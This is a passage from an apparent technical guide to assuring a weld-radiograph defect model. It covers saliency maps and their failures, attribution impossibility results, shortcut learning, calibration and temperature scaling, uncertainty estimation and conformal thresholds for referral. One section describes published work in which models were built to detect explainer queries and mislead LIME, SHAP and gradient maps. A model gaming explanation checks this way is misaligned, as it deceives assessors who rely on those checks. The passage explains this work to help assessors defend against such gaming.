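The maps did not reliably reveal a shortcut when it was a blurred background. They also gave no clear warning on films without the tag, because there was no tag to highlight. In a study with 200 participants, those who did not know what shortcut to look for failed to conclusively reject the faulty models with any type of explanation.

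*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, contrary to the general conclusion, that some post-hoc explanations can help detect unknown shortcuts. The score measures how far explanations of models with a shortcut diverge from those of models without one. This is useful for research, but a plant with one suspect model has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

### Repeating the explanation after a small change

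A developer can also add faint grain to a film image, shift the image by two pixels or adjust its brightness, and then recalculate the map. If the score stays at 0.90 but the highlight moves from the pore to the edge of the film, nobody should present the map to an inspector as the reason for the output.

However, a stable map is not necessarily faithful. Guided backpropagation produced stable maps even after the researchers had randomized learned weights in the network. Stability can also conflict with accuracy. In 2022 Hidde Fokkema and colleagues proved that attributions which always change smoothly can be wrong about which way to change an input near a decision boundary.

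### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

In medicine, researchers often check whether a saliency map highlights the same areas a doctor would. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven methods on ten findings, including lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding as a reference, and a separate group outlined them again to show how much human experts differ. The main comparison used only X-rays where the network had correctly detected the finding.

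Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap with the reference was 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often. Results varied greatly by finding. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared several times on one X-ray. This is a concern for pore detection, because pores can have the same features.

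The maps could also be poor even when the network's diagnoses were good. The network detected support devices such as tubes with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the maps or the network caused the poor results. If a network uses a hospital tag, a faithful map will highlight the tag and score zero for overlap with the disease. Measuring overlap shows how well a map locates a defect, which matters to a radiographer, but does not test whether the map is faithful. *Saliency-Bench*, a set of standard tests for visual explanations, also scores them partly by how well they match human reasoning.

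Grad-CAM ranked much lower on another measure. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* revealed the highlighted parts of chest X-rays gradually and tracked how quickly the model's prediction score recovered. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than a random selection of pixels (0.683), while a version of integrated gradients scored 0.735. The paper advises caution because the measure disagreed with visual inspection and with a related measure.

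### Conflicting and manipulated explanations

Developers often run several explanation methods and hope that they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often found that methods disagreed about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked patches similarly (correlation 0.90), but the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, were almost uncorrelated (0.001). When shown conflicting explanations, data scientists relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide in 86% of their responses.

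Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, as with the two Shapley baselines. Agreement does not prove that explanations are faithful, either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks so that different explanation methods agree more about them. A supplier could train a model this way and then present the agreement as independent confirmation.

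A dishonest supplier could also build a model that produces misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered inputs, many of which look nothing like real data. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that detected such inputs. It predicted reoffending from race alone on real records but used an irrelevant feature on altered ones, so LIME presented the irrelevant feature as the important one. In 2019 Juyeon Heo and colleagues adjusted networks' weights so that gradient-based maps became misleading, with little loss of accuracy.

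An assessor should not rely on explanations that the supplier has chosen and produced. It is harder for the supplier to cheat a test that runs the model on pairs of realistic inputs that differ in one respect, such as race or an identification mark.

### The impossibility theorem

A better version of SHAP would not solve these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a limit on every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear, in a narrower sense than usual, if each attribution depends only on that feature's own function when the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature.

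The theorem concerns what happens when someone changes a feature within a chosen range around the actual input. Does the score rise, or does it react at all? It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the chosen range.
- The model is flexible enough to behave in any given way inside the range and to bend freely outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally are.

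Under these assumptions, any rule for drawing conclusions from the attribution satisfies:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity and specificity here are the lowest values across all the models considered. If a rule has at least a 90% chance of detecting any model that reacts to a watermark, it will also wrongly flag some models that ignore the watermark about 90% of the time or more, so it does no better than guessing.

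If density is a model's only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the film's score minus the baseline score. Suppose two such models both give 0.9 for the film and 0.1 for the baseline, so density's attribution is 0.8 in both. At the film's density, one model's score is still rising as density increases, while the other's has peaked and is falling. A reader therefore cannot tell from the 0.8 whether a darker flaw would score higher.

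Real training may never produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed features directly and compared the effects with those inferred from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image experiments tested individual pixels, which is a little unfair to methods that people use to look at regions, although the proof also covers groups of features.

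More recent work on language models supports this. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.26 between SHAP's ranking of a model's internal features and their measured importance, and almost no correlation for the direction of the features' effects.

Despite the theorem, attributions are reliable for linear models, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, a developer can change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether changing the pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, the test would detect over 90% of the models that react and never flag one that doesn't. The number of runs grows exponentially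 with the number of pixels, so the test is practical for checking a specific suspected feature but not for searching the whole film.

### Hospital markings on chest X-rays

Explanations have still helped researchers find real shortcuts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. A network trained on X-rays from two of them, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health, had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two, but only 0.815 at the third. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the National Institutes of Health X-rays. Ranking X-rays only by which of the two they came from gave an AUC of 0.861, so a network could do well without using any information about the lungs. Adelard's hypothetical case closely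 resembles this one.

The researchers then trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was correct for over 99.9% of X-rays from those two systems. Its activation maps highlighted the metal marker that technicians place at the corner of the image. Covering the marker would not have fixed the problem, because in a sample of 100 X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 squares in the map were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty.

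The maps also failed to reveal some differences. One emergency department's scanners had stored images with black and white reversed, and the researchers noticed this only when they looked through the X-rays themselves. Heatmaps are poorly suited to features that cover the whole image, which is also why the blurred backgrounds went unnoticed.

A controlled experiment provided much stronger evidence that networks use the hospital system as a cue for pneumonia. When both training sites had equal rates of pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those sites and 0.732 at the third site. When the researchers selected X-rays so that almost all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training sites and fell to 0.641 at the third.

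### Claims an explanation can support

Researchers had not agreed on a standard test of faithfulness by late 2026. Shanklin and colleagues expect several measures to remain in use because the general idea of faithfulness is too open-ended for a single measure. A developer should therefore decide what claim the explanation has to support, and choose the tests, before looking at any maps.

For the weld model, suppose the maps highlight the identification letters on 30 of 300 flagged films. This is a good reason to investigate, but the planted-tag experiment shows it could be a false alarm. The developers can cover the letters on all 300 films, or swap them between sound and defective welds, and see which decisions change. If 24 films go from flagged to cleared, the model relies on the letters, and the developers can retrain it on films without them. If no decisions change, the formula for test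 sizes gives 95% confidence that the letters determine the outcome on less than 1% of similar films.

That result would apply only to the letters. The model could still identify which workshop a weld came from by the film's grain, the scanner or the exposure. EASA lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges of machine learning, and no collection of explanations can guarantee that absence. A map can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut appears on the films someone examines, in a form that person can recognise.

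A safety case can therefore use explanations to support a claim that the developers looked for particular shortcuts and removed those they found. Explanations can also help the developers decide what to test next and which films to collect. But they cannot support a claim that the model uses only the weld, so the developers also need to test it on films from workshops that contributed no training data.

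## Measuring and correcting the model's confidence

Even after developers have removed every shortcut they can find, the radiographer still needs to know how likely the model is to be right about a particular film. The model's confidence score can be used as that probability only if it is well calibrated.

### What calibration means

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a formal definition. If Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the right answer and P̂ the model's confidence in its answer, the model is perfectly calibrated when

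$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

If a model is calibrated, a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p is right. Suppose the weld model answers "defect" when its score s is above 0.5 and "sound" otherwise. Its confidence is s for a "defect" answer and 1 − s for a "sound" answer, so a film that scores 0.03 is a "sound" answer with a confidence of 0.97.

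Few outputs have exactly the same confidence, so testers sort them into ranges, called bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{share right}_b-\text{mean confidence}_b\big|$$

Here is an example with 1,000 outputs. All the weld numbers in this section are invented.

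| Outputs | Mean confidence | Share right (95% interval) | Gap | Confidence after scaling | Gap after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 90% (87–92%) | 0.05 | 0.877 | 0.023 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 70% (65–75%) | 0.10 | 0.716 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 55% (45–64%) | 0.05 | 0.567 | 0.017 |

Before correction, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.065. The model is overconfident in all three bins. Its average confidence is 87%, but only 80.5% of its answers are right.

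A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct outputs on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, but this model's all lie below it. The usual diagram does not show how many outputs are in each bin, so testers should print the counts beside the points.

### Why training can produce overconfident scores

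The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. If that probability is 0.95, the loss is about 0.05, and raising it to 0.99 cuts the loss to about 0.01. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, training can keep lowering the loss just by making the network more confident. The network makes more mistakes on new films than on the training examples, but its scores stay high.

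Guo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on the same images rose. Developers who choose the most accurate version of a network can therefore end up with a badly calibrated one.

Deeper and wider networks also had larger calibration errors, as did networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights. The researchers do not claim that these features cause the errors. The results surprised them because a 2005 study had found that neural networks were generally well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks.

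### Correcting the scores with a temperature

Temperature scaling divides the network's last number, z, by a constant T before turning it into a score:

$$s_T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on validation data, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

Suppose this gives a T of 1.5 for the example above. A confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a z of 2.94. Dividing by 1.5 gives 1.96, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.877. The same steps turn 0.80 into 0.716 and 0.60 into 0.567. The ECE falls to

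$$0.6\times0.023+0.3\times0.016+0.1\times0.017\approx0.02$$

This calculation scales the bin averages to keep the arithmetic short. In practice, the software scales all the outputs and then sorts them into bins again.

Scaling keeps the films in the same order and does not change any answer if the threshold is 0.5. Developers have to adjust any other threshold to keep the answers the same. If the plant flags films above 0.40, a film that scored 0.38 will score 0.42 after scaling, and the plant will start flagging it unless the developers raise the threshold to 0.433.

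In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it cut another network's ECE from 5.5% to 1.9%. A correction with many adjustable values overfitted its validation data and raised the ECE on bird photographs from 9.2% to 21.1%. Simple corrections are a sensible default for weld films because plants have few examples of defects to fit a correction to.

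### Calibrated but useless

A model can be perfectly calibrated but unhelpful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can achieve perfect calibration by reporting the overall frequency of each class for every input. If 1% of welds are defective, a model that scores every film at 0.01 has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help the radiographer choose which films to read.

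The Brier score also takes account of how well a model separates different cases. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\text{confidence}_i-\text{result}_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If every output in the example has its bin's average confidence, the score is 0.1465 before scaling and 0.1422 after. Poor calibration accounts for 0.0048 of the score before scaling and 0.0004 after. The remaining 0.1418 does not change, because scaling cannot improve the model's ability to distinguish defects from sound welds.

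Ovadia and colleagues warn that the Brier score is insensitive to rare events. A model that scores every film at 0.01, the base rate of defects, has a Brier score of 0.0099. The model in the earlier section on testing, which flags 99% of defects and 5% of sound welds, would get 0.0083 if it gave all flagged films one calibrated score and all cleared films another. The two Brier scores are close because 99% of the films are sound. Testers should therefore report a model's Brier score together with the base-rate model's Brier score and the miss rate.

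### How a good average can mislead

The choice of bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.60, of which 80 are right, and 100 answers at 0.90, of which 70 are right. If a single bin covers everything from 0.5 to 1, its average confidence is 0.75 and 75% of its answers are right, so the ECE is zero. If the two groups fall in separate bins, the ECE is 0.20.

Small samples can cause the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at 0.90, the measured gap will average about 0.05 by chance. With 2,000 answers, it will average about 0.005. These gaps do not cancel out across bins because the ECE uses their absolute values. Using many bins on a small test set will therefore make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

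When most welds are sound, the ECE can also be low even if the model's high scores are badly wrong. Suppose a model gives 200 of 20,000 films an average score of 0.90, but only 120 of those 200 show a defect. The other 19,800 films average 0.004, which matches the 80 defects among them. The ECE, calculated here from the defect scores, is only 0.003, even though the scores that matter most to the radiographer are 30 percentage points too high. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between average score and defect rate in any bin and would be 0.30 here. It is more suitable for high-risk uses, but a bin with very few films can distort it.

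Errors in the model's confidence may also cancel out across subgroups. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.80, half on films from a fixed X-ray source and half on films from a portable one. If 90% of the answers for the fixed source and 70% of those for the portable source are right, the overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the model's confidence. But a radiographer reading films from the portable source would see three wrong answers in ten instead of the expected two.

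Labels set by majority vote can hide a model's overconfidence. Suppose seven in ten radiographers would call a mark a crack. The vote records it as a crack, and a model that gives such marks a score of 0.99 will look well calibrated against those labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) identifies this kind of ambiguity as a neglected source of calibration error. Testers can avoid the problem by recording every radiographer's opinion.

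### Noise and lack of knowledge

A model can be unsure for two reasons. A film may be too grainy for anyone to tell a small pore from a speck of dust, which is an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Or the film may show a flaw unlike anything in the training data, which is an example of epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge. More training films would help the model recognize the unfamiliar flaw, but they would not resolve the ambiguity in the grainy film.

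A single score of 0.5 does not reveal which reason applies, so developers often compare several networks. The standard calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a score of 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 0.5. It takes the entropy of the networks' average score and splits it into two parts:

$$\text{total}=\text{average entropy of each network}+\text{disagreement between networks}$$

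If two networks both score a film at 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it counts as noise, so the plant might take another radiograph. If one network gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the total still 1 bit, but 0.92 bits now come from disagreement between the networks, so the plant might look for similar training films.

### Comparing several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately from different random starting weights. The system averages the networks' scores, and developers can use disagreement among the scores as a sign of missing knowledge. An ensemble of five networks needs five times as much computation to train and run as one network, and five times as much storage.

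Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. The software processes the same film many times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and averages the results. This takes no extra storage, but each additional pass adds computation.

Bayesian methods treat each weight as uncertain and estimate which combinations of weights are plausible given the training data. Exact calculation is impractical for a large network, so developers use approximations. Variational inference learns an average and a spread for each weight, which doubles the storage. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the trained weights, based on how sharply the loss rises as they change. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) describes another method, SWAG, which fits a bell curve to copies of the weights saved during training. Developers can reduce the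 resources any of these methods needs by applying it only to the last layer, although the last-layer versions that Ovadia and colleagues tested did worse than an ordinary network on altered images.

*Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) describes dropout as suitable for factories with limited computing power. A plant that reads 20,000 films a year handles about 55 a day, so it could easily run a five-network ensemble. The assurance work would be harder, because the ensemble is a new model that needs its own test and its developers must keep track of five sets of weights.

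### How far the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

The standard calculation does a poor job of separating uncertainty due to noise in the data from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge. Mucsányi and colleagues applied it to twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the two estimates. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also scarcer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They had more success using two separate tools, a specialised detector of unfamiliar images and an ordinary network's uncertainty, which had a correlation of only 0.15.

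Disagreement also fails when all the networks make the same mistake, as networks trained on the same films often do. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods on real inputs with simulated outcomes, so that they knew the true uncertainty. Most methods tracked the spread of plausible answers but missed the model's own bias.

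Modern training practices may make it harder to separate a network's lack of knowledge from noise. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.985 between the estimated lack of knowledge and the true noise when developers started from a pretrained network, but only 0.312 when they trained one from scratch. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that the estimated lack of knowledge can vanish as networks grow.

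However, some evidence suggests that models can estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes networks with a separate part for each estimate, where one part learns from prediction errors and the other from ambiguity in the labels. This design substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five datasets. A weld plant that wanted to copy the approach would probably need several radiographers to label each film.

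Researchers have not settled on a definition of epistemic uncertainty. Many define it as the part of uncertainty that more data can remove, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some lack of knowledge remains after any amount of the same kind of data. Suppose the films of every weld in a batch show the same faint line, which could be a crack or a harmless groove. A thousand more films would show the same line, but cutting open one weld could reveal which it is.

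Developers who want to use separate estimates should test them by changing one source of uncertainty at a time. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) explains that tracking the right source is not enough, because an estimate may also respond to the other one. Developers can add known amounts of grain to films and check that only the noise estimate rises, then leave one type of flaw out of training and check that only the knowledge estimate rises. They should also check the size of each estimate, since noise estimates in *DeepUQ* (2024) rose with the added noise but many were too high or too low. Until an estimate passes these tests, the plant should rely on the total uncertainty.

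### Calibration when conditions change

Confidence scores that match a model's accuracy in one workshop may not match it in another. Ovadia and colleagues tested this in 2019 by applying 80 distortions, such as blur, to ImageNet photographs. The table shows the median and 75th percentile of the expected calibration error (ECE) across the distorted versions.

| Method | Networks | Runs per image | ECE exceeded by half | ECE exceeded by a quarter |
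|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 1 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 128 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 10 | 10 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method deteriorated as the distortion grew, but ensembles deteriorated least, and five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. On a dataset of advertising clicks, temperature-scaled scores were less well calibrated under shift than unscaled scores.

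Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer networks tend instead to be underconfident on the ordinary photographs in ImageNet. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one such network, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. Distortion raises a network's confidence relative to its accuracy, so as distortion increased, the underconfident networks at first became better calibrated. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removed this benefit. Under the two most severe levels of distortion, temperature scaling raised another recent network's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

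Developers of weld models should not assume that newer networks will stay well calibrated as errors increase. Hekler and colleagues adapted such networks to medical images. When they distorted photographs of skin, calibration got worse as errors increased, as it had with older networks. Temperature scaling helped less with breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays than with skin images.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested two networks on chest X-rays from a different source than the training data. They had fitted the temperatures to 202 X-rays from the original source, where the networks were underconfident, so every T was below 1. Applying these temperatures to the new X-rays did not consistently improve ECE, and it raised average confidence in wrong answers in all four combinations of network and disease, in one case from 0.721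 to 0.764.

The four increases are weaker evidence than they look, because any T below 1 makes a model more confident in every answer, right or wrong. The researchers had also used the same 202 X-rays to choose the best version of each network, which could have inflated the networks' measured performance on them. The lack of improvement in ECE is more useful, because it suggests that a small sample from one site is a poor basis for correcting scores at another.

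*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the most practical advice. The team trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes in the data, including new mammography scanners and different stains on tissue samples. The best overall results came from adapting foundation models (large networks already trained on broad data), calibrating each network separately and then averaging the predictions of three of them as an ensemble. Adding unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images, helped single networks but often made ensembles worse. Methods that improved calibration on changed data often worsened it in the original conditions, so developers have to decide which conditions matter more.

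Performance on the original data alone is not enough to choose a calibration method for use elsewhere. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ranked calibration methods for medical models that combine images and text, first on familiar data and then on data from elsewhere. Across 30 comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.06. Each comparison involved only a few methods and is weak evidence by itself, but together they give no reason to expect the best method in one hospital to be the best in another.

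A change in the defect rate is easier to correct. Suppose developers calibrate the weld model on a test set in which half the films show a defect, and a score of 0.90 really does mean a 90% chance there. The odds of a defect are 9 to 1. In the plant, only 1% of welds are defective, so the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. If defective and sound films otherwise look the same as in the test, the odds for that film become

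$$9\times\frac{1}{99}\approx0.09$$

This is a probability of about 8%. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it never moves a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. Developers can instead subtract a constant from z, here ln 99, or about 4.6. To do so, they need a good estimate of the plant's defect rate, which they must update if the rate changes.

### What to show an assessor

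An ECE by itself is almost impossible to assess. The developers should also provide:

- **The data.** State which films they used to train the network, fit the temperature and measure the result. No weld should appear in more than one of these sets.
- **The counts.** Give the number of films and the number of defects in each bin, with a 95% interval for the share right. Checking a score of 0.90 to within five percentage points takes about 140 independent films, and checking it to within two takes about 860.
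- **The measures.** Show the reliability diagram, the ECE with at least two choices of bins, and the Brier score beside that of the base-rate model.
- **The classes and subgroups.** Report defects and sound welds separately, then each type of flaw, X-ray source, range of metal thickness and workshop, much as the FDA recommends for groups of patients.
- **The mistakes.** Give the average confidence for missed defects and for false alarms.
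- **A new site.** Repeat the measurements on films from a workshop that contributed nothing to training or calibration, with and without the temperature correction.

Assessors should look most closely at the lowest scores, because the plant will clear those films without a radiographer reading most of them. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 films scoring around 0.001 has a defect, the developers need about 3,000 such films by the earlier formula for test sizes, each confirmed as sound by another method. The plant clears enough films to supply these in about two months, but someone still has to inspect 3,000 welds that the model has already passed.

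## Deciding when the system should refer a case to a person

Once developers have checked the model's lowest scores, the plant has to decide how low a score must be before the model clears a weld by itself. All other films go to the radiographer. Researchers call this selective prediction, because the model acts only on the cases where it seems reliable enough.

### Trading errors against referrals

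A selective model has one part that makes a prediction and another that compares a confidence value with a threshold, then accepts the prediction or abstains (*When should we trust the annotation?*, 2026). A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate among accepted cases changes with the share of cases accepted.

The table gives four points on such a curve for a plant with 20,000 films and 200 defects a year. (All the weld numbers in this section are invented.)

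| Films referred | Share referred | Defects cleared | Defect rate among cleared films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 200 | 1 in 100 |
| 378 | 1.9% | 20 | 1 in 981 |
| 1,188 | 5.9% | 2 | 1 in 9,406 |
| 4,160 | 20.8% | 0.2 | 1 in 79,000 |

The error rate among accepted cases, like overall accuracy, is a poor target when defects are rare. In the first row, this rate is only 1% even though the model misses every defect.

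One way to pick a point on the curve is Chow's rule, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes as the best strategy when errors and abstentions have known costs. For the weld model, the plant should refer a film if its probability p of showing a defect satisfies

$$p>\frac{\text{cost of a referral}}{\text{cost of a missed defect}}$$

If a referral costs £20 and a missed defect costs £200,000 on average, the plant should refer any film with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a defect. This rule works only if the system's scores are accurate probabilities, and the developers would need about 30,000 films with confirmed results to check a score of 1 in 10,000.

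A referral can also require more than the radiographer's time. In the weld radiograph example in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), anomalies in a random sample of pipework films trigger further testing. The paper judges models by the UK principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under that principle, a plant should keep lowering the threshold until the cost of further referrals is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove.

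Reviewers can read only a limited number of films a day. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), each referred case joins a queue, so the penalty for a referral depends on how many cases are already waiting. If a plant radiographs 4,000 welds during a shutdown of 20 working days and refers 6% of them, its radiographer receives 12 films a day. A radiographer who can read only 10 a day will have 40 left at the end. Rushing to catch up is not safe. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers whose performance changes as their workload grows, and sets upper and lower limits on the number of cases they receive. A plant should plan its review team around its busiest weeks, because managers with a backlog will be tempted to raise the threshold for referral.

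### Ranking a new film among past defects

Conformal prediction can set the threshold without calibrated scores or costs. Suppose the developers have a calibration set of 499 films of defective welds that they did not use in training. They run the model on these films and sort the scores. Then a new defective weld arrives.

The method assumes that the 500 films are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new film's score then has a 1 in 500 chance of taking any given rank among the 500.

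Suppose the plant clears a film only if it scores below the fifth-lowest calibration score. The model misses the new defect only if at most four calibration films score lower, which puts the new film among the lowest five of the 500. The chance of this is

$$\frac{5}{500}=1\%$$

In general, setting the threshold at the k-th lowest of n scores keeps the average miss rate at or below k/(n + 1). Tied scores cannot push the rate above this limit, because the plant refers any film that scores exactly at the threshold.

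This argument does not depend on how good the model is. A model that scored films at random would also miss about 1% of defects, but it would refer about 99% of sound welds. Conformal prediction controls the miss rate, and a better model achieves the same rate with fewer referrals.

Researchers usually describe the method using sets of possible answers. A film's set might contain "sound", "defect", both or neither. Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the right answer. The plant clears a film only if its set contains "sound" alone. If the sets include "defect" for 99% of defective welds, the miss rate is at most 1%.

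### From an average to a 95% claim

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. In practice, they collect one set, fix one threshold and use it for years. If their 499 films happen to include few faint defects, the threshold will be too high, and the plant will miss more than 1% of defects for as long as it uses that threshold. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that coverage varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution, and that the standard guarantee controls only the average.

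The developers can calculate the chance of an unlucky set. Call a defective film "hard" if its score is in the lowest 1% of the scores that the model gives to defective films in general. A threshold at the k-th lowest calibration score has a miss rate above 1% only if fewer than k of the 499 films are hard. Each film has a 1% chance of being hard, so the number of hard films follows a binomial distribution:

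$$P(\text{miss rate}>1\%)=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{499}{j}\,0.01^{j}\,0.99^{499-j}$$

For k = 2, the chance of no hard films is 0.7% and the chance of exactly one is 3.3%, which add up to 4.0%.

| Threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth-lowest score | 1.0% | 44% |
| Fourth-lowest | 0.8% | 27% |
| Third-lowest | 0.6% | 12% |
| Second-lowest | 0.4% | 4% |

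To claim a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the plant must therefore use the second-lowest score. Vovk (2012) proved the general formula in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. The formula is exact when scores vary continuously.

The same calculation gave the earlier figure of 473 films for a test that allows one miss. Developers should not normally choose a threshold after seeing the test results, but they can here because they fix the rank in advance and the formula allows for whichever score has that rank. If they tried several ranks or models and kept the one with the fewest referrals, the 95% claim would no longer hold.

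The stricter threshold also creates more work. Suppose a threshold set at the fifth-lowest score, 0.030, refers 5% of sound welds, and one set at the second-lowest, 0.012, refers 9%. The radiographer would then have to read 792 more films a year under the stricter threshold, or about three more each working day.

Small calibration sets are much less reliable. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, classified images of colon tissue with a coverage target of 90%. With only 10 calibration images, average coverage was above 90%, as the theory requires, but 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared.

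### Individual films, subgroups and new conditions

Even the 95% claim concerns defective films as a group. It does not mean that a particular cleared film has less than a 1% chance of hiding a defect, or that the miss rate is below 1% for every kind of flaw. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under the age of 25. The weld model that met its 1% target but missed every large crack failed similarly. The claim also no longer holds if new films are not exchangeable with the calibration films, for example because the plant has changed its X-ray source.

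Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual image. Vovk proved this for images and other inputs that never recur exactly. Imagine two plants whose films look the same, but in the second plant, any film almost identical to the one being inspected comes from a defective weld. Such films are so rare that neither plant has one in its calibration set, so a rule cannot use the calibration data to tell the plants apart. A rule with 99% coverage for every film in every possible plant must include "defect" for this film at least 99% of the time in the second plant, and therefore about as often in the first, where the weld may be sound. The same reasoning applies to every other film, so the rule would refer at least 99% of them.

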